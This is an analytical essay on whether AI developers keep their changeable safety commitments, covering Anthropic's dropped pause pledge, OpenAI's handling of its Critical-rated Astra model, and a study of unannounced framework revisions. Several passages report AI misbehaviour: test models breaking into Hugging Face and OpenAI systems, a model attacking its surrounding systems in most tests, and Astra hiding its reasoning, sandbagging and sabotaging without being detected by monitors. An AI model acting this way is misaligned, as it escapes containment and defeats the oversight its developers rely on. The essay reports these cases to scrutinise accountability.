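Anthropic might have had to do a lot in November to keep its old promise. Zinner reports that Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, according to Zinner, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic's last policy before the rewrite required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. For a model that dramatically sped up AI research, Anthropic would have needed enough security to stop a hostile government from stealing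 the weights.

Under the old policy, Anthropic might therefore have had to choose that month between extraordinary security measures and a pause. It could still have used the escape clause if a rival with weaker safeguards was close behind, but it would then have had to state publicly that AI systems, including its own, posed a serious risk to the world. By dropping the promise in February, Anthropic avoided having to make that statement, as well as a possible pause.

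### Should candour make the next promise more believable?

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, and thought this showed more integrity than breaking it quietly later. GovAI gave the company credit for honesty too. But Anthropic was less frank in other places. Karnofsky wrote that the move away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change in the new policy, yet in its official announcement Anthropic explained why it could not meet its strictest requirements alone without ever using the word "pause". GovAI also noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy's list of risks without explanation.

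Candour of this kind should affect trust in a company's reports differently from trust in its promises. A developer that admits something embarrassing is more likely to be telling the truth about its test results. But if it says honestly that it won't stop while its rivals continue, it makes sense to believe it and expect less restraint from it.

Critics also have to consider how their reaction will affect other companies. Suppose a developer would lose 10 points of trust by announcing a reversal, and 30 if it were caught making the same change quietly. If it thinks the chance of getting caught is one in four, it expects to lose 7.5 points by staying quiet, so it stays quiet. If it thinks the chance is one in two, it expects to lose 15, so it announces the change. An open reversal should therefore damage a company less than a hidden one. But if critics forgave every open reversal completely,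 a company could escape any promise by announcing that it had changed its mind.

Anthropic's record since February is a better guide to whether it will keep its new promises than its explanation for breaking the old one. It reached its Roadmap goal on testing its own safeguards almost three months early. It has continued to report on its risks, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. This record is a reason to expect more reports and more progress on the Roadmap. It is little evidence of whether the company would give up a large advantage, because none of these promises required it to.

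On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026). In April, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would find an excuse to go ahead with almost any model if holding back was expensive. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. In early December, the pause was only days old, and it was too soon to tell whether it would meet either condition.

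## Have AI companies kept changeable commitments when keeping them was expensive?

Anthropic had promised to pause, but it withdrew the promise before any model forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. OpenAI still had a similar rule in August 2026, when one of its models, Astra, came up against it. Over the next few weeks, OpenAI held back some of its training, spent more on monitoring and limited who could use Astra's hacking abilities. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

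The episode is hard to interpret because OpenAI had another reason to slow down. OpenAI later recounted in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in July, models it was testing had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Astra was not involved.

### What OpenAI had promised

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, required the company to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had already described a High standard, with a list of security practices and examples of safeguards, but had not written a Critical one. It would therefore have to stop work and also set the conditions for restarting. After that,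 it would still have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk for as long as development continued.

OpenAI had lighter duties before a model formally reached a threshold. It had to start work on safeguards once the model seemed likely to reach it, and give extra protection during development to any model it forecast would reach the Critical level.

The company kept considerable discretion. It put the instruction to halt in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by weighing all the evidence rather than relying on a single test score. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and need not wait for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint. The board can reverse the decision.

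OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Almost sixteen months later, the framework still had no Critical standard, even though OpenAI had a model that might be Critical.

### From the July incident to the release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Between the July incident and 18 August | Stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | No halt, because OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level |
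| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Work on safeguards, and extra protection during development |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that it would change the framework | The same |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new requirements | The same |
| 1 September | Placed Astra at the Critical level | A halt to further development until it had specified a Critical standard |
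| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities reserved for selected users | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in OpenAI's judgement |
| By 29 September | Pulled the release of a newer model | The same test for any release at this level |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the two-week halt applied only to the newest models it meant to release. Immediately after the July incident, the company had also stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

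Soon afterwards, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused only the development activities that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated testing environments and tighter limits on network access. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first.

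### Did OpenAI follow its own text?

Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical, so only the lighter duties applied, and OpenAI seems to have met them. Anthropic's old rule counted a model as over a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. That rule would have applied sooner, but OpenAI had never promised to follow such a rule.

The instruction to halt took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the threshold. By then, OpenAI had announced the controls it required for Astra and judged them good enough for release. It had also restarted its largest run four days earlier. OpenAI did not have to stop if requirements announced in blog posts count as a Critical standard, but it should have halted development if the standard had to appear in the framework beside the High one. The text allows either reading because OpenAI never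 wrote down where the standard should appear or how detailed it should be.

OpenAI also has an escape clause that lets it lower its safeguards, but it does not appear to have used it. It must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. None of its announcements about Astra in August or early September invoked the clause. This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, though it may have had no grounds to use the clause.

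OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on its judgment that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. In OpenAI's tests of whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models, when given very hard tasks, would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

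OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. OpenAI relies on that reasoning to monitor its models. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

The framework covered situations like this. If a High or Critical model could undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards was supposed to hold up anyway. OpenAI replied that its evidence came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. OpenAI may well be right, but the words "sufficiently minimize" give outsiders no way to check.

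### Would the July incident have caused the halt anyway?

The incident is the best explanation for the two-week halt. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks after the incident to harden its training infrastructure, and Fortune (2026) also linked the halt to the incident. The framework did not call for a halt at that stage.

The range of models the new rules cover supports the same conclusion. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for all evaluations that involve tools, on any model at least as capable as Sol. It had rated Sol at the High level, so the Critical rule cannot be the reason for this requirement. More likely, OpenAI added it because it had not been monitoring the model that escaped during the July incident. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what that model could do (Constantin, 2026,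 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Almost any company would want to close such a gap in monitoring, whatever it had promised.

According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. This is weak evidence, because a company in this position would rather look principled than embarrassed.

The framework's influence is clearer in OpenAI's handling of Astra itself. OpenAI announced new controls within a day of its finding, although Astra had nothing to do with the incident. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including everyday use by its own staff, and gave the finding of 7 August as the reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

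The framework may also have made it harder for OpenAI to play down its results. The company had defined the Critical level long before it had a model that came close, so it had to decide whether Astra met a published description. It told the public when it could not rule this out. Without that definition, it could have said only that Astra's test results were impressive.

The extra controls for Astra were less dramatic than the two-week halt, but they are stronger evidence that the framework influences OpenAI's decisions, because without an influential framework OpenAI would have been less likely to add them than to halt training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the framework is influential. If OpenAI was 90% likely to halt training after the incident with an influential framework and 80% likely without one, the halt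 raises the observer's estimate to only 53%. If the extra controls were also 90% likely with an influential framework but only 45% likely without one, they would on their own raise the estimate from 50% to 67%.

The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute because OpenAI cited the incident and the Astra finding together, and either could have been enough. OpenAI also said it was setting higher standards for the environment where the run would take place.

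OpenAI had other reasons to be careful too. It had listed its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model, so protecting the public also meant protecting itself. Self-interest may have been part of its motive, as it seems to have been in the chemical industry's voluntary programme. OpenAI also had a legal reason to follow its framework, since California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

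### How much did the halt cost?

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. It did not say how much money this cost.

OpenAI did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. That percentage applies only to the work OpenAI monitors, so Constantin's description of it as a fifth of the machine is too broad. If a third of the company's computing power went into such work, monitoring would add about 7% to its total needs. This is still a lot of money for a company of OpenAI's size, and the expense continued after the halt. OpenAI now also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools.

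Some of the burden falls on customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards might mistake legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, for an attack and slow or stop it. Customers who defend computer systems for a living had to wait for Astra's most advanced abilities because OpenAI first gave access to a small group of testers.

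The delay was short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. It also held back a large training run meant for future versions of Astra, but restarted the run 10 days after revealing the hold. Smaller-scale training continued throughout. This pause was much shorter than the one Anthropic's leaders feared, which might have lasted for years.

Most of the security experts quoted in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision to slow down. One expert, Nick Mo, thought that restricting legitimate customers would only make things harder for defenders, because criminals could already use freely available models with similar abilities. John Strand said the companies had warned others about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier and then failed to put them in place themselves.

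In the earlier formula, the gain from ignoring the rule, G, was perhaps a few weeks' head start. The loss of trust, L, would have been unusually large, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny over the July incident and had just said publicly that its next model was dangerous. Concern for its reputation should lead a company to follow its rule under these conditions, and it may have done so here. OpenAI's behaviour is much weaker evidence of what it would do if following the rule meant giving up a year while a rival moved ahead.

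So the halt was a moderate setback for OpenAI. The incident probably caused the two-week stop, while the framework helped determine how OpenAI handled Astra afterwards. The public can reasonably conclude that OpenAI will accept a setback of that size for safety just after an alarming incident.

### The launch that OpenAI called off

OpenAI may have given up more at the end of September. On 29 September, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn a model release and that GPT-6.1 was likely to face delays. By early November, OpenAI's *Safety* page linked to two other models in the family, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but the only Astra model it listed was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI seems to have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and gone ahead with the others.

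Cancelling a launch is usually more expensive than delaying a training run, because the company has already paid to build the model and loses the sales. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue the newer version would have brought in.

It is also unclear how much the framework influenced the decision. OpenAI could not release a Critical model unless it judged the safeguards sufficient, so the cancellation is consistent with the rule. But it had released GPT-6 Astra, also rated Critical, less than four weeks earlier, so the rating alone cannot explain why it cancelled the successor. Security concerns can also put off customers and officials, and a company with no framework might have cancelled the launch for that reason.

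### A rewrite in the same weeks

On 18 August, while its largest run was still on hold, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. It wanted to combine its new safeguards for training and release, and to better account for what future models could do. According to Axios, most of the framework dated from 2023.

OpenAI had committed to halt until it specified a Critical standard, so writing one was the proper way to end a halt, even though the timing looks suspicious. How demanding the standard is matters more than when it was written. If OpenAI simply wrote down what it had already done for Astra, it would meet the new standard automatically.

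No new version of the framework appears to have come out by early December 2026 to compare with the old one, but other OpenAI documents hint at the company's thinking. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models, though it was still working on a framework to put this into practice. In November it described its safeguards from research through to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

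A rule requiring documentation before each major run would be stricter than OpenAI's present framework. OpenAI now mostly assesses its models before release, and examines a model during development only if it forecasts a severe risk at that stage.

There are also hints that OpenAI may want to rely less on acting alone. In October, it wrote that slowing development would take collective action by the leading companies and government measures to change their incentives. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pause commitment. OpenAI could believe this and still keep its own promise to halt, but it has not yet had to say whether it will.

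The part of the new version most worth checking is how it handles AI that improves itself. The present framework has a Critical threshold for this too, with the same instruction to halt until OpenAI has specified a standard. A model reaches the threshold if it can do AI research at a superhuman level, or if for several months it makes possible a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Hardly anyone at OpenAI would want Astra to break into a hospital's computers, but the company would very much like a model that speeds up its research. Halting development at that point would mean giving up the advantage just as it arrived, so keeping this promise would be a far harder test than anything OpenAI faced in August.

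### How companies scored on their promises to the White House

One company's conduct over two months is a narrow basis for judging an industry. The broadest study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises covers eight earlier commitments, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 and nine others joined later. These included testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

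In the 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

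A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria. The company may still have protected its models, since it has good reasons not to tell thieves exactly how it guards them. This secrecy is a weakness in the promise as well as in the scoring, because outsiders cannot penalize a company for breaking its promise if they cannot tell that it has.

Checking whether companies follow their safety frameworks is harder still. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, described earlier, covers what companies wrote, not whether they complied. Anthropic's framework provides for a yearly outside review, but OpenAI has not committed to letting an outsider check whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI's framework does provide for outside experts to test models and safeguards in some cases, and employees can report suspected violations internally. Anyone assessing what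 OpenAI did in August has to compare its announcements with its rules.

Companies have met commitments on time in some other cases. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology, and Anthropic had activated stronger protections for similar reasons a month earlier. These safeguards took substantial work, but neither company had to stop developing its best models. The cases are therefore better evidence that companies will invest in safeguards than that they will give up a lead.

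### Why disclosure scores cannot predict restraint

An insincere developer has reason to keep its easy promises, and publishing test results is usually easy. Two developers could therefore both score 90% for disclosure, and a year later one might pause for safety while the other rewrote its promise instead.

Adding up scores can also hide the promise that matters most. On a rubric of thirty equally weighted items, a company that keeps twenty-nine easy promises and breaks one expensive one scores 97%. Giving the expensive promise more weight would help only if the company had already had to choose between keeping it and avoiding the expense. Until then, a researcher can record only that the company made the promise and has not yet broken it.

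A company can improve its score while giving up a constraint. Anthropic would probably have scored higher on a rubric that measured only disclosure after its February rewrite, which added regular Risk Reports. OpenAI had the best score on the White House commitments about a year before it discovered that it had not been monitoring one of its most dangerous models.

A very low score is still a bad sign, because a company that will not even publish a report on time is unlikely to give up a profitable lead.

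Researchers assessing newer promises, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, could learn more by following individual decisions. Each time a company reaches a threshold, they could record what its rules required, what it did, how much money or time it gave up, and whether it had changed the rules beforehand. OpenAI's announcements provide much of this information for August, but not how much money it gave up. In other cases, it may be hardest to establish whether the company had already weakened the rule.

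## Can the public see when a commitment has been weakened?

A company loses trust by weakening a promise only if somebody notices. The company in the earlier example would keep its word only if the chance of punishment was at least 56%. If half of all weakenings go unnoticed, that chance is at most 50%, so the company will drop its promise even if everyone who notices punishes it.

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework if both are public. But the documents are long, so most people will rely on the company's own account of what it changed.

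### How companies report their revisions

The fullest account a company can give of a revision is a redline, which marks every word added or deleted. An itemised changelog lists the changes one by one. A prose announcement, usually a blog post, describes the revision and the reasons for it. Some companies publish no account at all. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) sorts the revisions that developers had published by September 2026 by which of these accounts, if any, came with them.

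| Form of account | New versions |
|---|---|
| Redline | Anthropic 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 |
| Itemised changelog | Anthropic 2.0 and 2.1; OpenAI 2; Google DeepMind 3.1; Meta 2; Microsoft's February 2026 version |
| Prose announcement | Anthropic 3.0; Google DeepMind 2.0 and 3.0; Naver 2.0 |
| None | All four xAI revisions |

The other five developers with frameworks (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had not yet published a second version.

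Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly every line, so it might not have helped much. In the version history entry for 3.0, Anthropic mentions the new Risk Reports and Roadmaps and links to a post explaining the rewrite, but leaves out the pause commitment. Someone who read only that entry would think the company had added to its promises.

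Even with a redline, readers have to work out which edits matter. The redline for version 3.1 has 15 marked passages. Zhu judged six to be editorial and found that the other nine made five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. In its notes, Anthropic described two minor updates that it said did not significantly change the policy, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. The notes did not fully identify two of the five changes, which concerned how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports and which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Neither change seems major, and Anthropic's description may be fair, but readers could check it only by going through the redline.

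Companies also sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases, most of which only fixed links or typos. In March 2025, however, Meta changed its framework's scope and its condition for withholding a model, but still called the document version 1.1. By deleting a few words from the statement of scope, Meta excluded models that matched the most advanced ones but did not exceed them.

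### Counting what the accounts leave out

Zhu looked for every commitment in twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, counting any statement in which the company undertook to do something, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu then looked for the matching passage in the later version to see whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each earlier commitment, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and as an addition if it appeared only in the later version. The final list had 710 entries.

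A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, for example, but renumbering a section is not.

Zhu counted a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the company named the commitment or its general area but did not explain what had happened to it. For instance, Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence", without mentioning that the discussions could become less frequent. A change was silent if the company's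 account did not even identify the right area.

This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

xAI has no rate because it published no accounts. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30%. The lenient rate suits a reader who will follow up a vague hint by opening both versions. The strict rate is better for someone who needs the company to spell out what it did.

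Strict rates ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's version 3.1 to 86% for Microsoft's revision. The result depends partly on how finely Zhu divided the text, since a company can change five commitments in one section and mention only the general theme. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%.

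Longer accounts were not much more complete. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to establish this. The strict rate was 70% for prose announcements and 61% for itemised changelogs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Anthropic's largest revision, change by change

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has 86 material changes from version 2.2. Twenty-six were additions, and 56 of the other 60 weakened, removed or moved a commitment.

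Anthropic's account of the revision ran to about 14,000 words, but Zhu found that the company used it to announce only 28 of the 86 changes. It partly announced 31 and did not announce the other 27. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 67% (58/86) if partly announced changes count as unannounced, and 31% (27/86) if they don't.

Anthropic announced the end of its general pause commitment. The removal of its promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances also counts as announced, because Anthropic had explained that it was giving up commitments of this kind.

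Anthropic announced only part of its change to the rule for when to carry out a full risk assessment. Version 2.2 required one after a fourfold increase in a model's "effective compute" (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power), or after six months of improvements to the way people could use a model. Version 3.0 replaced these triggers with a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic publicised the new schedule but did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

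In one of the silent changes, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also took its plans for security audits out of the policy. Similar but more general wording appears in its separate, published compliance framework for regulators, but Anthropic's account of the revision did not point readers there. Earlier versions of that framework are also hard to check. Its changelog describes four versions, but Zhu could find only the latest.

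Zhu counted only what the company published. Zhu left out Holden Karnofsky's long post on the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, because he was giving his own views, so a determined reader could have learned more than these figures suggest.

Anthropic released version 3.0 while Stelling, Murray and colleagues were still working on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks. They used version 3.0 as an example of a company explaining a change openly. This is compatible with Zhu's findings, because Anthropic gave its reasons at length but did not list everything it had changed. The reasons are most of what a reader needs to judge whether the company acted in good faith, but finding out which promises still stand requires a full list of changes.

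### Are companies quieter about weakening a promise?

Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. The share falls to just under half if the 173 additions are included. So the companies were adding new commitments while loosening many existing ones.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account, though in some it was tiny. On the lenient reading, the figures were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to have mentioned the general area of a change about equally often whether they were weakening or strengthening a commitment, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had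 become weaker than that it had become stronger.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a good example. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it made progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 dropped the number and compared progress with "historical rates" instead, though Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

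OpenAI left one weakening out of the changelog for its 2025 framework. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing. The 2025 version left outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this. Meta, by contrast, wrote in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so a company can disclose a weakening in one line.

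Zhu considers two explanations. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook smaller changes that followed from them. That would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings are left out more often. Organisations may also prefer to publicise what they have added and say less about what they have loosened. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything, since the writers may have been more enthusiastic about the new features.

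Stelling and colleagues had already found weakenings without a clear justification at the two companies whose revisions they compared in detail. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety arguments in light of new testing, but in the next version it said it might do so if it judged this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

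Stelling and colleagues note that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public document, or it may have learned that a commitment was badly designed. Without an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell these cases from a retreat.

### How reliable are the percentages?

Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of coding in Zhu's study under Zhu's direction, and several further runs of Claude models served as checks. Zhu, who had written the coding rules and knew the expected results, then settled the disputed cases alone. No other person coded the changes independently.

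The models and Zhu mostly agreed on whether and how a commitment had changed, but they agreed less on whether the company had announced the change. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments and got strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. It is therefore reasonable to believe that companies leave roughly half to two thirds of their changes at least partly unexplained, but the lenient rate could change a good deal if other people did the coding.

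Eight revisions from six companies are also a small sample, and Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. The rates give every material change equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as holding a yearly meeting less often. If companies announce the changes that matter most and skip the minor ones, the public may be better informed than the rates imply.

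### What version histories can do

Defenders of changeable commitments argue that reneging hurts a company when anyone can look up the old text. Zhu found every version of the twelve frameworks that the search identified, often in the Internet Archive when the company's own site no longer had the file. Software can compare two documents in seconds, and language models can now help sort the edits. A company that quietly weakens a commitment should expect somebody to find out eventually.

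A few people regularly check for changes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a public log called Watchtower that records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. GovAI compared Anthropic's rewrite with earlier versions, as described above. In 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of its main risk categories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quoted the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, and did not accept OpenAI's argument that society as a whole should deal with the problem.

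Detecting an edit is much easier than deciding whether it matters. In August 2026, the automated tracker ConductAtlas (2026) recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The only change was that a link on the web page now led to a different featured article. The tracker rated the change as minor, but people who get many such alerts may stop reading them.

A company can also weaken a commitment in practice without changing its text, and a version history will not show this. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases that The Midas Project followed. In August 2025 xAI committed not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Zhu found that in June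 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general description of acceptable risk and published no account of the change.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time called for safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

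Both cases came to light because someone compared the framework with what the company did. This takes longer than comparing two documents, and it depends on the company publishing enough about its models.

### What reaches a wider audience

News outlets report the largest changes quickly. The day after OpenAI published its 2025 framework, *Fortune*'s *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A week after Anthropic's rewrite, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the company had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. But a reporter on deadline who relied on OpenAI's changelog would not have learned that the company had removed its promise of outside access.

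How easy a change is to explain probably matters too. OpenAI once removed "military and warfare" from the forbidden uses in its usage policy without announcing it. The change drew immediate criticism, some of which appears in AI Now Institute's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare*. Dropping a ban on military use is easy to understand, but it would be much harder to interest the public in the removal of "e.g. 2x" from a threshold for AI research.

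In July 2026, an NPR station in Illinois carried an item from WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, according to an outside review. That review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels.

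The broadcaster's word "quietly" fits some of the changes better than others. Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment in February 2026, and Meta was blunt in its changelog about weakening its own commitments. But when Anthropic first loosened its commitment in 2024, it replaced a promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and did not mention this in its changelog. A listener would have been roughly right that commitments were getting weaker, but misled about how open the companies had been.

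Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, complained that the method penalises companies that let others download and adapt their models. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can check it against the frameworks of at least some of the companies.

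Like the White House scores, the grades can fail to show that a company has dropped a promise. Anthropic came first with a C+, a few months after giving up its best-known commitment, though the reviewers recommended that it reverse the change.

A radio item gave people a chance to hear about the changes, but it does not show that they knew or cared about them. As with the missed climate targets, many people who would disapprove of a change may never hear of it.

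Those who do care have few ways to respond. A customer could leave a developer that weakened its pause pledge, but according to the institute, the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened theirs. Voters can ask for regulation, but they would have to care more about AI safety than about the many other issues they vote on.

The company that would gain 50 by dropping its promise, and lose 90 if punished, has an incentive to keep it only if the chance of punishment is at least about 56%. If critics rely on the company's own account and react only when it clearly announces a weakening, Zhu's figures put that chance at about 30%, for an expected loss of 27. If they also follow up every vague hint, the chance rises to 67% and the expected loss to 60, more than the gain of 50. Specialists who read the full text could raise the chance further. But if only half of the weakenings they find lead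 to punishment, even perfect detection produces an expected loss of just 45, and the company breaks its promise.

Better redlines would therefore help most where an audience already has some power over the company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He noted that five of the nine had completed its survey, after little initial interest. He has an obvious reason to think the index works, and filling in a survey takes little effort. Stelling and colleagues argue more specifically that companies often respond to public assessments when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how they get on with regulators.

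## What can employees rely on, and can they hold a company to its word?

If companies care about their safety record partly because it affects whom they can hire, their own staff may be the audience they most need to satisfy. A commitment might help staff predict what the company will do, and so decide whether to join or stay. It might also give them something to hold the company to, which makes the commitment harder for leaders to drop. A commitment can do one of these without the other. Anthropic's staff used its scaling policy to get safety work done for over two years, but anyone who joined because of the pause commitment was relying on a promise that did not last.

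### How a written policy gets work done

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic describes one purpose of its original policy as "an internal forcing function", meaning something that makes people do work they might otherwise put off. Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest account of how this worked. He began advising on the policy about a year after Anthropic adopted it and joined the company full-time in January 2025.

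Karnofsky's main example is the effort to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical and biological weapons. It was part of ASL-3, the set of protections Anthropic activated in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that this risk was low. The work included building classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy.

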